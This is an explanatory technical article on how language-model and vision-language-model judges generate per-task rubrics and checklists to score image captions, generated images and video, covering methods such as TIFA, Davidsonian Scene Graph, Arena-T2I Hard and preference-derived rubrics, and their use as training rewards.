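# LLM judges with generated criteria for image descriptions, generated images and generated video

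## What does it mean for an AI judge to write its own criteria?

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates another AI system's output in place of a person. Developers use such judges to evaluate written descriptions of images (captions), as well as images and short videos generated from written prompts. They can give the judge the same list of qualities to look for in every task, or they can have a model write a new list for each task, which the judge then checks the output against.

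The model that produces the caption, image or video is the *generator*. A *criterion* is one checkable statement or question about its output, such as "there are exactly three apples". A *rubric* is the set of criteria for one task, sometimes with weights or score levels. A rubric made only of yes/no questions is a *checklist*. The *rubric writer* is the model that produces the criteria, and the *judge* is the model that applies them. The same model can do both. Because the judge needs to see images, it is usually a *vision-language model* (VLM), a language model that also takes images, and sometimes video, as input.

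The word "rubric" comes from education, where it means a marking scheme. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) expect a rubric's criteria to be stated in words, organised, independent of each other, and phrased so that another judge could repeat the check. They call a rubric "atomic" when every criterion is a yes/no proposition, so that the judge decides whether something holds rather than how much.

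A judge can work *pointwise*, scoring one output alone, or *pairwise*, choosing the better of two. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) describes one model trained to do both. For image generation, the model receives a prompt and one generated image with the pointwise instruction, or a prompt and two images with the pairwise instruction. Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, so developers gather a limited number of *preference pairs* (two outputs for the same task, with a label for the one people preferred) and train a *reward model* on them. A reward model is any model whose score or preference developers use to train a generator or to pick among its outputs, so a judge with a rubric can serve as one.

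### A prompt and its rubric

Take the prompt "a watercolour of three red apples on a blue plate, with no text". A rubric writer could break it into eight criteria. Suppose the generator returns a neat watercolour of four red apples on a blue plate. A judge that sees correctly gives these verdicts:

| Criterion | Verdict on the four-apple image |
|---|---|
| The image shows apples | Yes |
| There are exactly three apples | No |
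| The apples are red | Yes |
| The image shows a plate | Yes |
| The plate is blue | Yes |
| The apples are on the plate | Yes |
| The image looks like a watercolour | Yes |
| The image contains no text | Yes |

The image meets seven of the eight criteria, an average of 0.875. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes an image's reward the same way, with ten yes/no criteria per prompt, and uses one OpenAI model, o4-mini, both to write the criteria and to give the verdicts. Averaging is one of several ways to combine verdicts, and it is lenient, since this image scores 0.875 even though an illustrator who needs three apples cannot use it. But anyone who reads the list can see what went wrong. Earlier question-answering metrics for images also split prompts into small checks.

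### How judging worked before

Two prompts help show how older methods fall short in different ways: "a photograph of a teapot on a kitchen table" and "a teapot whose shadow is a flock of birds". In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that realistic prompts call for physical plausibility and creative prompts for novelty, so a standard that suits the first teapot may be wrong for the second.

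The simplest older method measures similarity. It relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and a text into another, and its training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used the cosine of the angle between the two vectors to grade captions:

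CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Here c is the caption's vector and v is the image's vector. The factor 2.5 only stretches the range, since the observed cosines ran from roughly 0 to 0.4. Most earlier metrics compared a machine's caption with captions that people had written for the same picture. CLIPScore used no such references, yet it agreed with human ratings better than the metrics that did on standard collections of literal photo descriptions. It also detected wrong nouns fairly well. Given two captions that differed in one noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", it scored the true one higher 87.2 percent of the time.

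Most of the apple prompt is harder than that. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, gave CLIP an image and two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped between the objects. It picked the correct caption 50 to 56 percent of the time on three datasets, where guessing gives 50. Red apples on a blue plate and blue apples on a red plate would get nearly the same score. A simple classifier could identify each object's attribute from the image vector alone at least 95 percent of the time, so the information is lost in the comparison between image and text. The word "three" is also a problem, since *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) reports that CLIP does not distinguish quantity words well. For "no text", *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that CLIP got negated objects right on exactly the examples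 where it got the plain objects wrong, which is what one would expect if the negation had no effect. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) attributes part of the problem to CLIP's use of a single vector for the whole image, at the expense of local detail. For the two teapots, CLIPScore measures only how well each one matches the words, not how plausible or novel it is.

Scalar preference models, which came next, also return one number, but they learn it from people's choices. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app in which users typed a prompt, saw two images and clicked on the one they liked better. They used more than half a million such examples to train PickScore, a version of CLIP adjusted so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores of two images, the predicted probability that a user prefers the first is exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) +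 exp(s₂)), so an image that scores one point higher has about a 73 percent predicted chance of being preferred. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 68.0 percent for human annotators guessing what the users had picked and 60.8 percent for unadjusted CLIP. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, trained a similar model, HPS v2, on 798,090 choices from hired annotators.

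These models predict taste well, but the problem is that they combine taste and how well the image follows the prompt in one score. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favoured prettier images than CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of following the prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that the annotators for HPS v2 ranked image quality ahead of the match with the prompt.

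Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested reward models on prompts that ask for things people usually dislike. They had a model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request features such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. They then asked reward models which of two images fitted the rewritten prompt better: one generated from it, or one generated from the original caption. HPSv3, a successor of HPS v2, agreed with the reference answer 38.1 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, while plain CLIP agreed 91.3 percent of the time. The reference answers came from a large VLM and agreed strongly with human ratings. Since CLIP did well, HPSv3's low score seems to come from its preference training rather than a failure to understand the prompts. Guo and colleagues don't call this a malfunction, because the models do what their makers trained them to do. Such a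 model may mark down the second teapot for its peculiar shadow.

A single score can also reflect preferences that nobody intended to measure, and a developer could not detect this from the score alone. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, edited 40 attributes of portrait photographs one at a time and recorded how the scores changed. In four of five preference models, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute. In one of their illustrations, four preference models score a visibly flawed face from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a 2022 generator, above a face from the far stronger GPT-Image-2 of 2026. This happens because the prompt for the first requested an attractive face and the prompt for the second an unattractive one.

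Judges prompted with fixed criteria do give reasons. *VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives general-purpose VLMs written rating instructions for each type of image task and has them explain themselves before scoring from 0 to 10. The judge first rates how well the image fits the prompt, then how natural it looks, with one fixed question about wrong distances, shadows or lighting and another about distortions and watermarks. The overall score is the square root of the product of the lowest fit score and the lowest naturalness score. With GPT-4o as the judge and no special training, the scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.4, close to the 0.45 correlation between human raters.

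The question about shadows suits the photograph of the teapot, but it penalises the generator for following the prompt when the teapot is meant to have a bird-shaped shadow. A perfect picture of that second teapot might score 10 for fit and 2 for naturalness, which gives √(10 × 2), or about 4.5, overall. The judge cannot correct for this, because Ku and colleagues withhold the prompt during the naturalness rating to avoid confusing the model.

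RubricRM, the system of Kan and colleagues, replaces the fixed questions with criteria it writes for each prompt. It gives each criterion a weight, describes what each score level means, and then scores two candidate images. An image's total is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights w add up to 1 and the scores s range from 0 to 4. The image with the higher total wins. Such a model can give weight to believable light for the first teapot and replace that criterion with one about the birds for the second, but it isn't guaranteed to do so.

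### Captions, images and video

The material a rubric writer works from depends on the task. For a generated image, the main source is the prompt. The writer can produce the whole apple rubric before any image exists, and the judge can reuse it for every image generated from that prompt. Feng and colleagues use this approach. RubricRM, by contrast, takes the two candidate images as input when it writes its rubric.

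For generated video, the prompt is again the source, but it leaves much about motion unstated. If a hand takes one apple off the plate, there should be three apples before and two after, and the apple should not pass through the fingers. No prompt spells out that last requirement. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), the judge starts from three fixed headings and adds new ones when the content calls for them. For a video full of movement and physical contact, it added a heading for action dynamics and physics.

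When the judge is scoring a caption, its criteria have to come from the picture, because the instruction is often no more than "describe this image", which contains nothing to check. Hessel and colleagues remark that people also judge captions by looking at the image and reading the text. For the four-apple watercolour, the right criterion is "the caption gives the number of apples as four", and a caption that mentions three apples fails. The rubric writer therefore has to interpret the picture accurately to write useful criteria, whereas for a generated image it can write them from the prompt alone.

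### Training on the verdicts

Developers also use rubric scores to train generators, often with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The generator produces several outputs for the same prompt, the judge gives each a reward r, and the method converts each reward into an *advantage*, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group). Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. Suppose the generator makes four images for the apple prompt, and they meet 8, 7, 6 and 3 of the eight criteria. The rewards are 1, 0.875, 0.75 and 0.375, with a mean of 0.75. Dividing by n − 1, as Feng and colleagues do, gives a standard deviation of 0.27, though *OR Else* (2026) notes that this convention varies. The advantages are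 then +0.93, +0.46, 0 and −1.39. If the second image is the one with four apples, training makes it more likely despite the surplus apple, because its reward is above the group's mean. If the other three images had met all eight criteria, the same image would still have a reward of 0.875, but its advantage would be −1.5 and the others would get +0.5 each. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others for that prompt.

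### Wrong criteria and wrong verdicts

Suppose the four-apple image scores eight out of eight. The rubric writer may have written "there are at least three apples", and the judge, counting four, correctly answered yes. Or the rubric may have required "exactly three apples" and the judge miscounted. The total is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the rubric or the judge needs to be improved.

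A rubric can omit a necessary criterion, such as "no text", so that a picture with a scrawled signature passes. It can also include a criterion that doesn't belong, such as "the lighting is photorealistic" for a watercolour. Other criteria are too strict or too loose, such as "at least three" when the prompt asks for exactly three. A reader can find all of these faults without seeing any verdicts, by comparing the rubric with the prompt or, for a caption, with the picture. Finding wrong verdicts requires holding the criteria fixed and comparing the judge's answers with what the output shows. Chen and colleagues distinguish the quality of the criteria ("generation quality") from the accuracy with which the judge applies them ("execution fidelity"). Kan and colleagues make the same separation in training. During the reinforcement learning stage, they freeze the rubric for each example and reward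 the model only for how it scores the images.

Either error can affect training. In the group with three perfect images, a judge that overlooks the fourth apple gives all four images a reward of 1. Every advantage is then zero, and the generator learns nothing about counting from that prompt. A rubric with "at least three apples" has the same effect every time, however well the judge counts. When one model both writes the criteria and judges the images, as in RubricRL, the errors may not be independent. A model that misreads a phrase in the prompt can write the misreading into the criterion and then confirm that the image satisfies it.

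## How is a prompt turned into a checklist for an image?

The method comes from research on text summaries, where a language model writes questions about a summary and a second model checks whether the full text gives the same answers. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to images by treating a prompt as a short summary of the image it should produce. A language model wrote questions about the prompt, and another model tried to answer them from the image.

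### Questions with expected answers

TIFA used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, to write its checklist questions. Hu and colleagues gave it 15 worked examples followed by a new prompt. In one pass, GPT-3 picked out the prompt's elements (its nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and short phrases), sorted them into 12 categories such as animal, colour, counting and location, and then wrote two questions for each element. The expected answer was "yes" for one question and the element itself for the other. For "a photo of three dogs", the element "three" produces "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the choices for the second question.

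To remove bad questions, Hu and colleagues had another language model, UnifiedQA, answer each one from the prompt alone, once by choosing from the options and once in its own words. They kept a question only if UnifiedQA chose the option GPT-3 expected and its free answer used nearly the same words (a word-level F1 score above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match). People then checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found only 7 unreasonable, for instance because none of the options was correct. The filter removes questions that the prompt doesn't answer, but it can't detect parts of the prompt that GPT-3 left out. If GPT-3 had ignored the words "no text" in the apple prompt, no later step would have restored them.

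The judge was a visual question-answering (VQA) model, a forerunner of today's VLMs that takes an image and a question and gives a short answer. The image's score is the share of questions it answers as expected:

faithfulness(T, I) = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Here T is the prompt, I is the image and n is the number of questions. Each m is 1 if the VQA model's answer matches the expected one and 0 if it doesn't.

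To test the score, Hu and colleagues had people rate from 1 to 5 how well 800 images matched their prompts. TIFA's Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. (Spearman's measure compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical.) They also had people answer 1,029 of the questions, and the best VQA model agreed with those answers 84.5 percent of the time. When the model gave an unexpected answer, it was wrong in less than a quarter of cases. In the rest, the image did differ from the prompt.

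### Atomic questions and dependencies

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found several faults in questions of this kind. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" combines two facts, so a "no" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it is another color. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" test the same fact, so it counts twice. VQA models also gave contradictory answers, such as that an image contained no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue.

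The Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) is their remedy. The name refers to the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose theory of meaning inspired the idea of breaking a sentence down into its simplest propositions. A language model does the work in three steps:

1. It lists the facts in the prompt. An entity such as "apples" stands alone, and so does a property of the whole image, such as "watercolour". An attribute comes with its entity ("red, apples"), and a relation comes with two ("on, apples, plate").
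2. It rewrites each fact as a yes/no question.
3. It records which questions depend on which others. One question is the *parent* of another if the second makes sense only when the answer to the first is yes.

Splitting the job into steps leaves room for more than 20 worked examples per step, compared with fewer than 10 when the model does everything at once.

The table below lists the eight criteria for the apple prompt in this form. Suppose the generated image shows three red apples on a blue tablecloth but no plate. A judge that answers each question separately may see blue under the apples and answer that the plate is blue and that the apples are on it.

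| | Question | Depends on | Questions judged separately | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are there apples? | – | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Are there exactly three apples? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Are the apples red? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Is there a plate? | – | No | No |
| 5 | Is the plate blue? | 4 | Yes | No (skipped) |
| 6 | Are the apples on the plate? | 1 and 4 | Yes | No (skipped) |
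| 7 | Is the image a watercolour? | – | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Is the image free of text? | – | Yes | Yes |
| | Score | | 0.875 | 0.625 |

The wording of question 8 matters because the score counts "yes" answers. "Is there any text?" would cost a correct image a point.

DSG counts the skipped questions as "no". If they were left out of the average instead, an image could score higher by omitting an object than by including it with errors. The image without a plate would meet five of six criteria and score 0.83, while an image with a green plate and the apples lying beside it would meet six of eight and score 0.75.

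Cho and colleagues tested both options, and also tried ignoring the dependencies entirely. With PaLI, a VQA model from Google, the correlation with human ratings barely changed: 0.571 with skipped questions counted as "no", 0.561 with them left out and 0.570 without dependencies. Agreement with people on individual questions changed much more, rising from 65.2 percent without dependencies to 73.8 percent with skipped questions counted as "no". Dependencies therefore matter much more to a developer who reads the separate verdicts to find out what went wrong than to one who only wants an average over many images.

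The questions also improved. Experts reviewed the questions for 30 prompts and judged 96.5 percent of DSG's to be atomic, compared with 78.5 percent of TIFA's, and 97.5 percent of DSG's to be free of duplication, compared with 65.4 percent of TIFA's. DSG's questions covered every fact that people had listed for those prompts. About 8 percent of the questions had no match in the human lists, mostly for harmless reasons such as splitting "two wheels" into a front and a back wheel. A few were impossible to judge by eye, such as whether the enclosure in "A group of giraffes are gathered together in their enclosure" belonged to the giraffes.

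DSG's better questions did not always bring its scores closer to human ratings. With PaLI as the judge, DSG's correlation with human ratings was 0.57 and TIFA's was 0.43. With InstructBLIP, another VQA model, TIFA was slightly ahead, at 0.46 to 0.44. The correlation also depends on which human ratings are used. Cho and colleagues collected new ratings for TIFA's prompts, and the combination of TIFA and VQA model that had reached 0.60 in the original test reached only 0.35 in theirs. A correlation from one study is therefore a poor guide to how well a method will agree with another group of raters. Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* that neither TIFA nor DSG was significantly better than CLIPScore at ordering images by their number of errors.

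### Longer prompts for stronger generators

TIFA's prompts averaged 10.5 words and about six questions. Current generators get nearly all such questions right, so the scores no longer distinguish well between generators. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) built a harder test from prompts that people had submitted to Arena, a public website where users vote on generated images. It selected 310 of the longest prompts with the most questions. These average about 430 words and 31 questions, with a maximum of 88 questions. One describes a portrait of a young woman in detail, including her lip ring, the words tattooed on her collarbone and the two pupils in each eye. It has 74 questions, and the best generator in the test failed about 17 of them.

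Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, writes the checklist once for each prompt. Its instructions call for one visual detail per question, complete coverage of the important details, a list of parents for each question, and nothing that the prompt doesn't mention or imply. The judge then sees the prompt, the image and the questions, and answers "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". The scoring rule for a question q is:

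y(q) = 0 if any parent of q has y = 0
y(q) = 1 if all parents have y = 1 and the judge answers "yes"
y(q) = 0 otherwise

The image's score is the sum of the y values divided by the number of questions. When a question fails, every question that depends on it also fails, whether directly or through other questions. For example, if the table is missing, the questions about the vase on the table and the roses in the vase fail too, as long as the writer has linked them that way.

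Ban and colleagues tested 11 generators, nearly all of them closed, meaning that people can use them but not download them. They had the same judge, Gemini 3 Flash, score images for the DSG prompts and for DPG-Bench, a 2024 benchmark with prompts of about 70 words. Six of the 11 show the pattern:

| Generator | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench | DSG prompts | Rank in Arena's public vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
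| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 0.970 | 0.946 | 3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.796 | 0.970 | 0.942 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.956 | 0.914 | 29 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 0.961 | 0.928 | 17 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.947 | 0.837 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 0.894 | 0.855 | 42 |

Imagen 4 Ultra is less than one point out of a hundred behind Gemini 3 Pro Image on DPG-Bench, but 17.5 points behind on the long prompts. The public vote doesn't predict the new scores well either. Recraft V4 ranked 29th in that vote but fourth of the 11 models here, probably because voters also care about how attractive an image is.

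Google's models wrote the questions, judged the answers and came first, so the results may be biased in their favor. Ban and colleagues checked part of this by having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write new checklists for the same prompts. Every generator's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro Image and xAI's Grok Imagine ended up nearly level, at 0.802 and 0.803. The judge stayed the same, so the test doesn't rule out bias in the verdicts.

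Ban and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the number of questions, since GPT-5.4 writes about 43 per prompt and Gemini about 10. The Gemini figure is hard to reconcile with the average of 31 that they report elsewhere for its checklists. A longer checklist also lowers a percentage score only if the extra questions are harder, so the cause may be that GPT-5.4 asked about finer details.

The agreement was also much weaker for single prompts. The correlation between the two checklists' 11 scores for one prompt averaged 0.67, compared with 0.99 for the generators' overall scores. Differences between rubric writers largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts, but they matter more in training, where a generator gets its reward one prompt at a time.

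### The checklist as a training reward

Ban and colleagues used the same kind of checklist to train two image generators that anyone can download, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev. They trained on 10,000 ordinary prompts from Arena, with about 18 questions per prompt. The judge was Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that was nearly as accurate and easier to run at this scale.

Training on the checklist alone made FLUX.1-dev more faithful to its prompts but lowered its PickScore, the preference score that mostly rewards attractive images. Training on PickScore alone raised PickScore and slightly lowered faithfulness. The obvious answer is to add the two rewards, but the one that varies more within a group of images can then swamp the other. They therefore used a variant of GRPO that turns each reward into an advantage separately and adds the results:

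A = (c − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c) + (p − mean of p) / (standard deviation of p)

Here c is an image's checklist score and p is its PickScore, with means and standard deviations taken over the group as before. On Arena-T2I Hard, this raised Stable Diffusion's score from 0.328 to 0.405 and FLUX's from 0.446 to 0.529. The trained FLUX model is about as faithful as the weakest of the 11 generators in the main test.

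People also preferred images from the trained Stable Diffusion model to images from six alternatives, choosing them in 64.1 percent of 1,899 pairs. That average includes a 95.5 percent win rate over a version trained on ImageReward, an older preference model. The win rate over the original, untrained generator was 55.9 percent.

It is less clear how much the dependencies contributed. Ban and colleagues trained another version with the same questions but no dependencies, and a Gemini judge preferred it to the full version in 45.8 percent of comparisons. On faithfulness alone, the full version won only 52.5 percent. They had to infer those faithfulness verdicts from keywords in the judge's written reasoning, which left 30 to 40 percent of cases unclassified. A flat checklist in the style of RubricRL, which mixes questions about content and beauty, did better on faithfulness than their method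 but lost overall. Adding the raw rewards, instead of using separate advantages, gave the more faithful image in 57.2 percent of comparisons. The version with separate advantages won overall only because its images looked better.

### One missing object, many failed questions

A benchmark can also handle absent objects without a dependency graph. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instructs the judge to look first for the object that a question is about. If the object is absent or unrecognisable, the judge must answer 0 to every question about its colour, material, position or action. This is simpler than a graph, but it relies on the judge to reach the same conclusion about the object each time. If the judge decides in one answer that there is no plate and in another that the blue cloth is a plate, nothing corrects the contradiction. In Arena-T2I Hard, the scoring program applies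 the rule, so the judge cannot give credit for the colour of a plate it has already marked as missing.

Liang and colleagues wrote nearly 18,000 questions for 2,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Each prompt has between 2 and 20 questions, and each question has a weight. An image's score is the weighted average of its verdicts, as in RubricRM, except that each verdict is either 1 or 0. The benchmark score is the average over prompts, so every prompt counts equally, regardless of how many questions it has.

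Under either version of the rule, a missing object lowers the score more if the prompt describes it at length. In the apple checklist, a missing plate fails three questions and missing apples fail four, while an oil painting instead of a watercolour fails only one. This matches the instructions Hu and colleagues had given their human raters, who were supposed to count a missing object's attributes and actions as missing too. But it also makes an object's importance depend on how many details the user happened to mention. A user who adds that the plate is "round, chipped and antique" makes the plate matter more than the apples, unless the rubric writer sets weights to prevent it.

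The rule also makes mistakes about parents more serious, whether in the criteria or the verdicts. Ban and colleagues give the example of a prompt for the Hindu god Vishnu with eight arms and a specified object or gesture for each hand. When Gemini 3 Flash answered all the questions together, it answered "no" to both questions about whether four arms extended from each shoulder, so the program skipped all eight questions about the hands. When the same judge answered the questions one at a time, it answered "yes" to both and went on to the hand questions, only one of which passed.

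The verdicts on the arms can't both be right, so the judge got one of them wrong. The dependency is also questionable, because a hand can hold a bow correctly even if the figure has seven arms. The questions about the hands should depend on whether there is a figure with arms, not on how many arms it has. Making "are the apples red?" depend on "are there exactly three apples?" would be the same mistake for the apple prompt, because an image with four red apples would lose credit for their colour as well as their number.

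### What the questions leave out

A checklist made from a prompt can miss things that people expect of an image but don't state. Decomposing "a photograph of a teapot on a kitchen table" gives questions about a photograph, a teapot, a table and a kitchen, and an image of a teapot with two spouts would pass all of them. The wording of a question can also leave an expectation unstated. Cho and colleagues describe a prompt for a sign that says "no dogs". The generated sign contained those words and others, so the VQA model answered that it said "no dogs". The human answer was "no", because people understood the question to mean that the sign should say only that. The model's answer was literally correct, but the question left out part of what the user meant.

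A checklist that splits a prompt into separate facts can also miss how they fit together. Liang and colleagues warn that an image can satisfy every question and still look unnatural or illogical. They therefore built a second, holistic judge, which reads the whole prompt, reasons about the image, deducts points for faults and gives a score out of 10. They compared both judges with experts' choices between pairs of images. When the checklist picked a winner, it agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, and the holistic judge agreed 71 percent of the time. Some of the holistic judge's advantage may come from training, because Liang and colleagues trained it on expert reviews but used a general-purpose model to answer the checklist.

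Their checklist also separates the generators poorly. Across 18 generators and variants, its scores ranged only from 0.86 to 0.97, much like scores on older benchmarks, while the holistic scores ranged from 6.11 to 8.95.

Style questions are also difficult to judge. Users put words like "highly detailed" and "elegant" in their prompts, so a rubric writer can easily produce "is the city highly detailed?" or "is the art elegant?" In Cho and colleagues' study, PaLI agreed with people on 83.6 percent of questions about colour but only 21.1 percent of questions about style. For real users' prompts, PaLI passed Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 89.7 percent of questions, while people passed the model on 46.9 percent. Judges have improved greatly since then. In a test by Ban and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash matched a human annotator's answers on 93.0 percent of questions. But a better judge can't resolve a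 question when people don't agree on what it means, and Cho and colleagues found that people disagreed about what counts as "highly detailed". Other style questions need expertise, such as whether an image resembles the work of a particular animation studio.

Ban and colleagues also found beauty hard to put into a checklist. They had Gemini write about ten questions per prompt on qualities such as lighting, composition and colour harmony, and trained with these questions instead of PickScore. The results were slightly worse overall and took about ten times as much computation. A score learned from people's choices, such as PickScore, may work better for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can describe.

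These checklists most predictably miss unwanted additions to the image. Every question comes from something in the prompt, and the instructions for Arena-T2I Hard forbid questions about anything else. An image would therefore lose no points for a bowl of pears behind the apples. The apple checklist includes a question about stray text only because the user ruled it out in the prompt.

WeGenBench shows how large this gap can be. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 0.97 on the checklist, tied for the highest score in the test. Liang and colleagues also gave each generator 2,000 prompts that asked for particular words in the image and compared the characters that appeared with those requested. Nano Banana 2 produced 82 percent of the requested characters, but only 43 percent of the characters in its images matched the request. Liang and colleagues attribute much of the extra text to automatic prompt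 enhancement, in which the service expands the user's prompt before generating the image and may add text of its own.

A checklist measures *recall*, the share of requested things that appear in the image, but largely leaves out *precision*, the share of things in the image that were requested. A program can calculate both for text in an image because it can list every character, but there is no such list of everything visible in a picture. A rubric writer can add constraint questions such as "are the apples the only fruit?", but if it works from the prompt alone, it has to guess what a generator might add and which additions the user would mind.

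## How are criteria learned from human preferences?

People's choices between images can show what they want even when their prompts don't mention it. If people keep rejecting pictures with garbled lettering, a developer can add a criterion about lettering that no prompt asked for. But a preference pair records which image people chose, not why. Someone who prefers one painting of apples to another may care about the brushwork, the number of apples or a signature in the corner.

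In four systems from 2026, a model proposes the reasons for people's preferences. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) each use human choices to prepare a single list of criteria, which the judge applies to every prompt. UnifiedReward-Flex (Wang and colleagues, 2026), which can add a heading for action and physics, and RubricRM (Kan and colleagues, 2026) write new criteria for each pair of outputs.

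| System | Criteria | Human choices used | Training of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric as Reward | One list of themes per task | As few as 100 | None |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 15 to 22 weighted rules for all prompts | 256 | None |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | Three fixed headings, with further criteria for each pair | About 100,000, half of them on video | Yes |
| RubricRM | Three to five weighted criteria for each pair | 31,835 for generated images | Yes |

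### Reasons written from single pairs

Auto-Rubric as Reward builds its list in four steps:

1. A VLM sees a prompt, two images and the human choice, and writes a rubric that explains the choice. Its instructions ask for separate yes/no criteria that a judge can check on one image without looking at the other. It writes five such rubrics per pair.
2. In a separate call, a VLM checks whether the rubric leads to the image people chose.
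3. If it doesn't, a model revises the rubric using the checker's criticism. After five failed revisions, the system discards it.
4. A language model merges the surviving rubrics into one list, grouped by theme. The judge uses this list for all later comparisons.

About 87 percent of the rubrics pass the check on the first attempt, and the system discards fewer than 4 percent. The high pass rate is weak evidence that the reasons are right, because the check uses the same pair that the model explained. If the chosen image has warmer light, a rubric about warm light passes even if people chose the image for another reason. Tian and colleagues also call the check a "weak safeguard".

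Tian and colleagues also describe the rubrics as prompt-specific, but only the drafts are. The published list for generated images has ten themes, such as lighting, anatomy, composition and legible text, with four tips each. None of the themes concerns whether the image shows what the prompt asked for. The judge still sees the prompt, so it can consider the number of apples, but no item on the list requires it to. According to the lighting tips, shadows should be natural and consistent, so a judge that follows them would mark down the teapot whose shadow is a flock of birds, as a judge using VIEScore's fixed question does. Users can correct this by adding the criteria they care about by hand, which Tian and colleagues designed the list to allow.

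The list of criteria makes judges more accurate. On HPDv3, the human preference dataset used to train HPSv3, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 76.6 percent of pairs without the list and 78.3 percent with it. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, agreement rose from 67.2 to 70.2 percent, and to 74.4 percent when the rubric writer drafted 20 rubrics per pair instead of five. A list can also help a judge that didn't write it. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.9 percent without a list, 77.5 percent with Qwen's list and 79.2 percent with its own, so the weaker model's list gave about half the improvement.

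The list reduced *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour an image because of where it appears, much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 91.7 percent of pairs in the benchmark's original order, but on only 61.5 percent after Tian and colleagues swapped the two images. The list narrowed this 30.2-point gap to 27.8 points. When the researchers also gave the rubric writer examples of human choices with written reasons, the gap fell to 8.9 points and average accuracy rose to 90.8 percent. The examples came from the training portion of the same benchmark, so they may also have conveyed its annotators' tastes.

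Tian and colleagues also use the judge to train generators, in a method called Rubric Policy Optimization. The generator makes two images for a prompt, and the judge picks one using the list. The chosen image gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −0.1. Each value applies equally to every step the generator took to turn noise into the image. GRPO would give two equally good images an advantage of zero, but here the judge always picks one. If both images show four apples instead of three, the prettier one still gets +1, and training also makes its extra apple more likely.

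They trained FLUX.1-dev this way with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detection to check for the requested objects and attributes, the generator's score rose from 0.66 to 0.77 without the list and to 0.80 with it. Using Gemini as the judge without the list therefore accounted for most of the improvement.

### Rules chosen by regression

AutoRubric-T2I tests its rules on many pairs together because a reason that explains one choice may not explain the next. Kao and colleagues first select 256 pairs with varied prompts and clear differences between the images. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash receives the prompt, both images and the winner, explains the choice, and turns its explanation into general rules. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, then answers whether each image, viewed separately, satisfies each rule. The score s for a rule is the probability that the judge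 assigns to "yes".

Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options, then finds a weight w for each rule. The predicted probability that people prefer image a to image b follows from the gap D between their scores, by the same formula as in PickScore:

D = w₁(s₁(a) − s₁(b)) + … + wₙ(sₙ(a) − sₙ(b))

The regression finds weights that make the human choices probable while keeping a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |wₙ| small. The penalty tends to give a weight of exactly zero to a rule that predicts little or repeats another rule, which makes the regression *sparse*. Kao and colleagues keep the roughly 20 rules with the largest positive weights. They exclude rules with negative weights because an image would lose points for satisfying them.

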